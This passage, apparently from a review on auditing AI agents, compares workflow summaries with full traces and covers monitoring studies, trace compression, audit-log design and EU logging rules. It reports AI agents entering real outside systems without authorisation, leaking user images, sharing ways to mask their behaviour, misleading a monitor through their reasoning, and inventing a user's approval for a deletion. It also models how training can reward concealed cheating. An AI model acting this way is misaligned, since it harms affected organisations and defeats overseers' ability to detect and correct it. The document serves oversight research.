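Wu and colleagues wrote three to five prompts for each task, gave them to an agent and picked one run per task that had gone wrong. In the news and book tasks, the prompt misstated what the user wanted, while in the other two the agent failed to follow the prompt. They replayed the recorded runs so that everyone who reviewed a task saw the same mistakes.

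Each participant reviewed two or three runs and had the graph for at least one. In every session, they could see the prompt, a checklist of the agent's progress and the finished output. With the graph, they could also open each step and see its inputs and outputs. They correctly judged whether the task had succeeded in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph (65%) and in 7 of 23 without it (30%).

In a statistical model that allows for differences between tasks and participants, the odds of a correct judgement were about 14 times higher with the graph. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 1.8 to 106, so the graph very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

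All four runs had failed, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored 100%. The study therefore can't show whether the graph makes people reject good work. Participants without the graph also lacked the full trace, so the graph supplied more information as well as a better arrangement of it. We still don't know whether the graph works better than a readable copy of the trace.

### Where the graph helped and where it didn't

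| Task | What went wrong | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | The prompt swapped the destinations of relevant and irrelevant articles | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Books | The prompt left out the separate sheet for non-fiction | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Customer reviews | The agent added old reviews along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| CVs | The agent accepted a fictional place as a location in Europe | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

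Half of the overall improvement came from the news task, where the graph showed both groups of articles going to the wrong place. In the book task, the graph had two branches although the user wanted three sheets, and one participant reasoned from this that "there should be a third branch."

In the customer-review task, the agent read the existing reviews but never used them to filter out the old ones. The graph showed this as a missing arrow, which most reviewers overlooked. A missing arrow is probably harder to notice than a missing branch, because readers can check the number of branches against the request, but to notice a missing arrow they have to consider what the agent did with each step's output.

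The graph helped least with the CVs. The agent had evaluated the candidates at the right point in the process but got a fact wrong, so the mistake didn't show in the shape of the graph. For run 873 of the payments agent, a good graph would show that the bank details changed after the verification, but a reviewer would have to open two boxes and compare the numbers to confirm that the agent paid a different account.

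With the graph, reviewers caught the error in 10 of 11 sessions when it was in the prompt, but in only 5 of 12 when the agent itself had made it, in the CV and customer-review runs. There were only two runs of each type, so the difference may be due more to the particular mistakes than to whether they came from the agent or the prompt. Still, it's a reason not to apply the 65% figure to an audit, where the agent's own errors are the main concern.

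### Understanding a run without catching its error

People with the graph named 94% of the agent's main steps, compared with 78% without it, and answered 82% of questions about the process correctly, compared with 57%. They also felt they understood the runs better, but still misjudged more than a third of them.

Participants' accuracy seems to have depended a good deal on how they reviewed. Wu and colleagues found from screen recordings that participants who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, and those who checked only the graph were right in 0 of 2. Participants who looked at both without comparing them were right in 4 of 8.

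People who compared sources, for example by checking the output against the prompt or rerunning a step, did best. They were right in 11 of 13 sessions with the graph and 6 of 10 without it. Participants chose their own methods, so those who compared sources may simply have been more careful. But comparing should also help in itself, because a reader can't tell whether a graph of what the agent did matches the request without also looking at the request.

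One participant who wrongly accepted the CV run saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and concluded that the task had worked. They compared this to reading a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry".

Participants then completed a similar task by adapting either the graph or the earlier prompt. They succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the graph and 13 of 23 with the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine participants preferred adapting the graph, six preferred adapting the prompt, and five said it depended on the situation. Six of the seven participants with recent workflow experience preferred the graph.

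Wu and colleagues had checked all of these graphs beforehand, so the experiment is good evidence for the value of a correct graph but doesn't show how people do with an unchecked one. Suppose the program had drawn a step that filtered out old customer reviews, because the prompt asked for only new ones. Reviewers would then have had a reason to accept the failed run, and might well have done worse than people with no graph.

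### More confidence, but no more errors found

The three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues are less encouraging. In each, 12 employees of a large technology company reviewed the work of a web-browsing agent. One task in the first study was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

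For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's actions, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, reviewers recognized that it was wrong 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is tentative.

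The reviewers' explanations are more informative than the ranking. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. This fits the CV result in the Trace2Flow study, since a box labelled "find the child's price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. A flowchart can even make reviewers more likely to accept a wrong answer if a sensible sequence of steps persuades them that the content of each step is correct.

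In the third study, reviewers used either the agent's ordinary trace display or a new interface that linked a checklist of requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Half of the answers were wrong, so reviewers could no longer score well by rejecting every answer. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77% with the new interface, or two more correct judgements out of 48.

Going by the published averages, reviewers missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The whole improvement came from correct answers, of which reviewers rejected two with the old display and none with the new one. With the new display, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale, but the average time they took to correctly spot a wrong answer fell from 271 to 230 seconds.

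The ticks on the checklist may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick. This study is therefore a better guide than Trace2Flow's to summaries that nobody has checked against what the agent did. But participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

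### Reviewing at work

Participants in these experiments knew their job was to judge the agent's work, but people may look less closely in ordinary use. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed often skimmed the output and the agent's summary of its changes for anything odd. Several treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed.

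For large code changes, the same developer had the agent trace the flow of data and draw a diagram of it, then used the diagram to check that the main components were present and properly connected. This is a sensible way to get oriented in unfamiliar code. But if the same agent writes the code and draws the diagram, one misunderstanding can appear in both, and the diagram will then match the code even though both are wrong.

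Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company, so the interviews show that these habits exist but can't establish how common they are. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which are easier to check at a glance. At least one read and approved every line of code for serious projects. Attention may also fade during a review. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details of what the assistant had produced.

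### Runs that last for hours

Reviewers most need an overview when a run is long. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested an overview tool with 14 researchers, who each submitted two research questions to an agent. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average, and each produced about 170 items, including papers, hypotheses and experiments. Participants reviewed one run in a chat window with a document viewer and the other in Atlas, which adds a tree of the agent's decisions and several ways to arrange its outputs.

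The tree includes an average of 28 directions per run that the agent put off or ruled out. The chat transcript mentioned these too, but participants often failed to find them there. They rated how well they could understand the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 with the chat window, and 13 of the 14 reported a lower workload with Atlas. Eight treated the rejected directions as a list of ideas to revisit, which they could not have done with a summary of only the successful path.

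Both groups had the complete transcript, so this comparison is fairer than Trace2Flow's. But it measured only participants' reports of their own experience, and Suh and colleagues say it doesn't establish that verification improved. That caveat is important because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' reviewers also felt more certain without catching more errors.

The one concrete case of a caught error comes from a week in which six of the participants used Atlas for their own research. The chat summary led one of them to believe an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

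Reviewers would probably miss some errors with either display. In earlier interviews for the project, a researcher said they had discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A tree with a node for that experiment would look the same for both sample sizes unless the node gave the size.

### Models that read traces

Companies can also have a language model review traces, but it can miss errors in long ones. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 148 traces of research and coding agents in which experts had marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the coding traces for identifying both the location and the type of an error. Scores fell as traces grew longer. The coding traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and were too long for three of the models to process.

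Those models are now several generations old, so their scores are out of date. Length is still a problem, though, and reading everything is expensive for a company with thousands of runs to check.

A model may do better if it knows which rules to check. *Willful Disobedience*, by Sharma, Barke and Zorn, describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and checks traces against them. On 424 customer-service traces, it found violations that a test of the final outcome missed. If the payments agent's instructions say to verify every supplier, such a tool could find run 412 without an auditor having to think of the rule.

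### Does condensing help a model or mislead it?

Shortening the trace is another option. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes LiteTrajEval, a system that reduces each trace to at most 50,000 characters and has a model review it in a single call. Fixed rules first label each step as normal, a warning or an error, based on its output. The system then compresses the results of tool calls and replaces repeated text with a reference to where it first appeared. If the trace is still too long, it trims the longest outputs, starting with the normal steps.

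Phan and colleagues compared this with AgentRx, which makes several model calls per trace. Both used the same model, GPT-5-mini, and both detected most of the failed runs. Within the runs each had detected, LiteTrajEval found more of the failures that human annotators had marked, to within one step:

| Failed runs | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| 44 runs by a general-purpose agent team | 40.2% | 66.2% |
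| 29 retail customer-service runs | 51.8% | 78.6% |

It also cost about a sixth as much. The result is weaker evidence for condensing than it looks, because the score counts only the failures found and ignores wrong guesses. A reviewer that listed every step would get 100%. As in the Trace2Flow study, every run had failed, so there were no successful runs for a reviewer to flag by mistake.

The customer-service traces averaged about 36,000 characters, well under the limit, so trimming can't explain much of the improvement there. The two systems also differ in their instructions and in the number of calls they make. The comparison shows that a cheap reviewer can do well with a shortened trace, but it doesn't establish that shortening the trace caused the improvement.

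The labels also show how condensing can remove evidence. On their own, the rules flagged a suspicious step in only 9 of the 29 customer-service runs. In the other 20, they labeled the steps that caused the failure as normal, so the outputs of those steps would have been among the first cut if the trace had been too long. The steps in run 412 would also count as normal, since looking up a supplier and paying it produces no error message. But LiteTrajEval normally keeps every step in order, so a reviewer could still see that verification was missing, which the one-line workflow doesn't show.

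None of these studies directly compares how well the same model finds errors when given the full trace and when given only a workflow. The closest evidence is Xu and colleagues' question test, in which model readers did far better with the full record than with the agent's reports. But answering a question about a known fact is easier than noticing an unknown problem, and a long record could make such problems harder to notice.

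In *TRACE*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use both the original trajectory and a compressed version. One part of their system compresses the whole trajectory into 16 vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model can process. Another part reads the original trajectory with these vectors attached and classifies the run as safe or unsafe. Hong and colleagues decided against judging from the compressed version alone because it would lose local details that might be critical.

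Across four models and three benchmarks, training a model with the compressed version of the trajectory made it 0.8 to 14.6 percentage points more accurate than training it on the task without that version. The gain was smallest on the benchmark with the shortest trajectories, which would make sense if compression mainly helps a reader connect distant events. In a separate test with increasingly long inputs, the system's safety score fell from 79% to 76%. The score of a rival system that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads fell from 78% to 55%, possibly because later material had displaced early clues.

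People can't interpret the vectors, so these results don't apply directly to graphs or prose. But they suggest using a summary to choose which parts of the trace to read closely, not to replace the trace. The payments agent may not need even that, because its runs have at most five steps and a model could read each one in full.

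## Keeping the record behind the summary: audit design, incidents and rules

A summary can direct a reviewer to the relevant parts of a trace only if the trace still exists and the summary shows where to look. Some recent systems let reviewers go from the summary back to the trace. Investigations of real incidents in 2026 also show what investigators can learn from complete records and how hard those records are to search.

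### From a claim back to the record

LEDGER, Kim and colleagues' graph-drawing system, has three layers. The bottom layer is an indexed, unchanged copy of the session's transcript. If the indexing code doesn't recognise an entry, it notes the gap. The middle layer groups the records into small units of work, such as a command with its output, and the top layer groups those units into phases such as planning, inspecting, executing and validating. Each phase keeps links to the records behind it.

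Every arrow has a label for the relation it represents. For example, "produces" connects an action to a file it created, "checked by" connects a change to a test, and "supports" connects evidence to a claim.

In one of two case studies, a coding agent had to add a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The function finds a shortest path that visits certain points in a given order. The agent read the library's existing code, wrote the function and ran tests, which passed. It then checked how similar functions handle a point that isn't in the network, added a guard for that case, wrote a test for the guard and ran tests again.

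The finished code contains a single function, and the agent's closing message reports one passing test run. LEDGER's graph shows two stages of work with separate evidence. The first test run covered the order of visits, and the later one covered the guard. A reviewer can start from the agent's claim that the work is complete, follow the "supports" arrows back to the tests and changed files, and open the original records.

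A reviewer can also see from the graph that the agent changed the function after the first test run. The tests in that run therefore covered only an earlier version, unless the second run repeated them. In run 873, the payments agent similarly replaced the bank details after verifying them.

The other case study, an analysis of air-quality data, shows that LEDGER can preserve a failed attempt. The agent's first script crashed because it needed a software package that wasn't installed. The graph connects the error to the repairs and the successful rerun. A workflow compiled for reuse would probably leave this history out.

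Kim and colleagues did not measure how often LEDGER's arrows are correct, or whether it draws the same graph each time from the same session. They warn that the model's groupings can be incomplete, unstable or wrong. A reviewer can check the groupings because the interface displays the original records and a log of how the system built the graph. But LEDGER identifies files from the text of commands and their output, so it could miss a file that a script changed without naming it.

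### When a link supports a claim

A claim can lack support even when the record links it to a source. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from steps that only influenced it. For instance, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. They call a link a "candidate" if content from a source may have flowed into a claim but the record doesn't establish that the source supports or undermines the claim.

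Suppose the agent in run 873 copied the new account number from the supplier's e-mail. An arrow from the e-mail to the payment would correctly show where the number came from, but not whether the account belonged to the supplier, which the missing verification should have established.

The evidence needed also depends on the type of claim. The matching tool call and its result can settle a claim about an action, such as "I ran the tests". To support a claim about an outcome, such as "The bug is fixed", the log needs a check that would have exposed the bug, ran after the last code change and passed. About a third of the claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted from coding agents' reports described outcomes, so matching claims to actions leaves many claims unchecked.

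Some outcomes do not appear in the trace. A successful *pay* call shows that the payment software accepted the instruction, but only the bank's records can show whether the money arrived.

### Replacing text with pointers

Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Trajectory Compression*, describe a system called WAAC that shortens an agent's history while the agent is working. Before each call to the model, WAAC decides how to present each field, meaning each separate value in a tool's input or output:

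| Treatment | What the model sees | When WAAC uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The original value | A later step needs the literal value, such as an identifier |
| Summary | A short statement of certain facts | A later step needs only the meaning |
| Pointer | A reference for retrieving the original | A later step may need to recover the original |
| Drop | Nothing | No unfinished step depends on the field |

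In a kitchen-planning task, for example, WAAC kept the exact oven temperatures and product names, summarised advice from a video, replaced archived web pages with pointers and dropped redundant search text.

WAAC chooses the treatment by working backwards from what the agent still has to do. Let $O_t$ be the unfinished requirements at step $t$, and let $\text{Req}(f,s)$ be the treatment of field $f$ that requirement $s$ needs. The minimum treatment is

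$$d_t(f) = \max\{\text{Req}(f,s) : s \in O_t,\ f \rightsquigarrow s\}$$

where $f \rightsquigarrow s$ means that $s$ depends on $f$, directly or through other steps. "Exact" ranks highest and "drop" lowest. If one requirement needs a summary and another needs a pointer, WAAC keeps the exact value, because neither substitute can do the other's job. It also keeps the exact value when it can't resolve a dependency. Experience from earlier successful runs can lead WAAC to preserve more than this minimum, but never less.

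On 147 tasks from PinchBench, a benchmark of office, research and coding work, the agent scored 87.6 with WAAC, 84.3 with the best rival method and 72.6 with its full history. The model also read about a quarter less text with WAAC than with the full history. On 200 long web-browsing tasks from the Odysseys benchmark, the agent completed 19.0% perfectly with WAAC, 15.0% with the best rival and 7.5% with the full history.

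WAAC's advantage over the full history was larger in long sessions. When the researchers chained 16 PinchBench tasks together, accuracy was 81.6% with WAAC and 46.3% with the full history. Keeping the full history in a model's context can evidently make its work worse, which is a good reason to separate what the model reads from what the company stores.

Pointers seem to have reduced how much text the model read, with little effect on its score. When the researchers replaced the pointers with the exact values, the model read 10.9% more text and its PinchBench score changed only from 87.6 to 87.1, a difference that could easily be chance.

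WAAC guarantees that no field receives a weaker treatment than its dependencies require, but only for dependencies the system has identified and requirements someone has defined. The guarantee is also based on what the agent needs to finish its task, which can differ from what an auditor needs afterwards. Once the payments agent has paid, there may be no unfinished step that depends on the verification, so WAAC could drop the result from view. The original would remain in storage, but nothing in the shortened history would prompt an auditor to retrieve it.

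Zhuang and colleagues did not test WAAC for auditing, but a developer could adapt it by replacing the agent's unfinished requirements with the auditor's questions. Under a rule that the verified account must match the paid account, the summary would then keep both account numbers exactly. It could replace the supplier's e-mail with a pointer to the original, and repeated documentation lookups with a count.

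Such a summary would still depend on the storage behind it. Before WAAC uses a pointer, it checks that the pointer leads to the right object and version, partly using a checksum, a short code calculated from the content. An audit system would need to repeat that check for as long as anyone might rely on the summary.

### What a workflow can establish without the trace

A workflow that someone has checked against the traces can be good evidence of an agent's typical procedure. More specific conclusions need more specific records, as the payments agent shows:

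| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent usually verifies suppliers before paying | A checked workflow with the number of runs behind each path |
| The agent skipped verification in run 412 | The complete trace of that run |
| The agent paid an account it had not verified in run 873 | The account numbers used in both calls |
| No run paid an unverified account | A test of every trace, with good reason to believe that the traces are complete |
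| The suppliers received their money | The bank's records |

An auditor can't use a workflow summary to show that something never happened, because the summary may have left it out. Keeping the traces makes it possible to show this, but someone still has to search the right ones. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found out how difficult that can be.

### Anthropic's search for rare incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in which a model had entered real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The incidents involved six runs, four in one incident and one in each of the others, or about one run in 23,500. A workflow describing the typical test would almost certainly have left out all six.

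Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September. The July review had relied on a search by AI agents because there were so many transcripts, and the search missed a set from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

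Finding the four known cases again is a useful test of the search, but a very small one. Even if the four were a random sample of serious incidents, a method that misses half of all such incidents would have about a 6% chance of finding all four. The result is much better evidence than a summary of typical runs could provide, but it does not prove that no other serious incident occurred.

The full transcripts also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July it had said that Claude appeared to attack real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as the model had repeatedly written in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic considered that reasoning biased and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's own statements.

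In one of its tests, researchers showed each tool result from the Claude Mythos 5 run, without the surrounding history, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly interpreted a result that way only three times, or about 1% of the time. The researchers also restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript with altered evidence to see whether its actions changed.

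Neither experiment would have been possible with only a summary. The summary "the agent believed it was in a simulation" would have kept the July explanation and left out the evidence against it. An automated monitor made a similar mistake when Anthropic tested it on the Mythos 5 transcript. Based on the model's reasoning, it treated the environment as simulated and so would have missed the incident.

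The same transcript gives another reason to keep the original history. Anthropic paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might shortly before the second compaction, but did so in about 40% of its answers immediately afterwards. This is only one run, but an investigator would need both the original history and the condensed version that replaced it to explain such a change.

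### OpenAI's log review and records held by others

OpenAI's review took longer. Two months after it first disclosed an incident, the company was still trying to establish what its agents had done, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, Reuters, September 25, 2026). One person briefed on the matter estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen cases of undesirable behaviour by mid-September. The number kept rising as staff went through internal logs, and OpenAI said the work would take months.

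The company had the logs, so at least part of the problem was finding the relevant events in them. Investigators may also have lacked permission to look. Reuters had previously reported that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged investigators from extending their inquiry to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. The research institute Data & Society (2026) recommends that organisations using agents require independent review and access to records relevant to incidents. Anthropic's agreement with METR partly meets this recommendation, since it covers interviews with employees and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

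By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A week earlier, the company had referred to dozens of organisations.

Seetharaman and colleagues reported that outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, discovered many of the incidents. The research group Transluce found details of the agents' activity in data on the open web (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Hugging Face, an AI model and data repository affected by one of the incidents, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

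Records held by someone else are valuable because neither the agent nor its developer controls them, but they may show what happened to a system without showing whose agent did it. Transluce, for example, could not clearly attribute some of the activity it found to OpenAI. The developer's trace can identify the agent but may be incomplete, so an investigator should compare the two where possible, just as an auditor of the payments agent should compare its trace with the bank statement.

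### How auditing can encourage concealment

Audits can deter misconduct, but they can also make concealment more worthwhile. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this effect in AI training. Suppose a monitor detects open cheating with probability $d_0$ and concealed cheating with the lower probability $d_K$. If concealment costs $c$, and training penalises a share $p$ of detected cases, concealed cheating pays better than open cheating when

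$$p > \frac{c}{d_0 - d_K}$$

For example, suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and concealment reduces the model's reward by a tenth as much as a penalty does. Concealed cheating then gets more reward on average than open cheating once training penalises more than one in six detected cases. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whichever behaviour gets more reward.

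A high enough penalty can still make honest work the best choice on tasks the model can solve, but only if the monitor sometimes detects concealed cheating. Otherwise, raising the penalty has no effect on it. *Fixed or just hidden?* therefore considers a second monitor that is not used in training and is better at detecting concealment. In one example, an audit of 500 episodes with this monitor would have an 80% chance of revealing the shift to concealed cheating well before it became more common than open cheating. A company can run such an audit on past episodes only if it has kept the records.

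How the auditor decides what to check also matters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) models a system that has to report which factors influenced a decision. If auditors concentrate on the factors the system reports as important, a report that lists none attracts no checks. In the paper's hiring example, a system that maximised its own reward would report nothing. Rewarding the system for each factor it reports creates the opposite problem, because it can gain by listing factors that had no influence.

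The same could happen with self-reports. If a company checks only the claims its payments agent makes, the agent can avoid scrutiny by claiming very little. Choosing cases at random from the log, or testing every payment against a rule, removes that advantage.

These results are theoretical, and the evidence from the 2026 incidents is mixed. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its four cases, but Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had used a largely abandoned wiki to share ways of masking their behaviour.

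Once auditors rely on logs, the logs become worth altering. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) reaches this conclusion from another model, in which more credible checks of where evidence came from increase the incentive to tamper with it. This is a reason to store the log where the agent can't edit it, and the paper adds that it is not an argument against auditing.

A developer can also make later changes detectable by chaining the records together. If $r_i$ is record $i$ and $H$ is a function that turns any text into a short code, the software calculates

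$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Changing one record changes its code and all the codes after it. If someone outside the company holds a copy of the latest code, nobody can rewrite the earlier log unnoticed. Few agent systems seem to offer this protection. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of it in the 71 works they surveyed. The method also doesn't check whether a record was true when it was written. For example, a chained log would have preserved the quotation Claude Mythos 5.1 invented, in which the user approved a deletion.

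### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The Act classes systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, among others, as high-risk. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use.

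Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. It must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system and control its logs.

The original Act would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company planning to rely on the delay should first confirm which date the law now sets for its system.

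A post-hoc summary would very probably not satisfy the Act by itself, because the Act requires keeping automatically generated records of events, and a summary is written from such records. The Act doesn't clearly require a full trace either. It lists minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data: the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other systems have to work out which events are relevant, and a log could conceivably meet the general wording without containing every argument and result an auditor would want.

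The payments agent probably falls outside these duties, since paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The same is true of most coding agents. Their owners may have duties under accounting, security or contract law, but the AI Act's six-month minimum would not usually apply.

Six months may be too short in any case. Anthropic found its January incident in August, when a company that deleted transcripts after six months would no longer have had the relevant one.

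### The costs of keeping everything

Storing text is fairly cheap. In Xu and colleagues' study of coding agents, a full record averaged about 167,000 characters. A million such records would take up roughly 170 gigabytes before compression, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and 481 million would need about 80 terabytes. Screen recordings and copies of every file an agent touched would take far more space, so pointers and stored checksums are useful for those.

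Privacy is a stronger objection. A full trace can contain passwords, customers' messages and bank details, and keeping it creates another copy for someone to steal or misuse. Anonymising the data may not remove the danger. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Reuters reported that the agents had access to the images because the company trains on anonymised user data. The images came from training data rather than an audit log, but people familiar with OpenAI's practices said that anonymised user data may still contain identifying information.

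A company can reduce the risk by encrypting traces, restricting access and removing passwords before storage. Deleting account numbers from the payments log would protect suppliers but make run 873 impossible to detect. Instead, the software could replace each number with a code calculated with a secret key. The auditor could then see that the verified and paid accounts differed without seeing either number. An ordinary checksum would be less safe, because someone could calculate the checksum of every possible account number and look for a match.

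Reading time is usually the largest burden. Spending one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's first scan flagged would have taken about 77 working years. Automated scans help, but they can also flag more cases than people can review. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model a regulator that uses AI to monitor companies and find that partial investment in monitoring can produce a backlog instead of deterrence. When reviewers have limited time, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

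This is a reason to improve searches rather than delete traces early, since a company can keep a record without reading it. Deciding how long to accept the privacy risk is harder. A reasonable compromise would be to keep full traces for a year or two, then keep only the consequential actions and the checks that preceded them. The company should also record which traces it deleted and when, so that a later auditor doesn't mistake a missing record for evidence that nothing happened.
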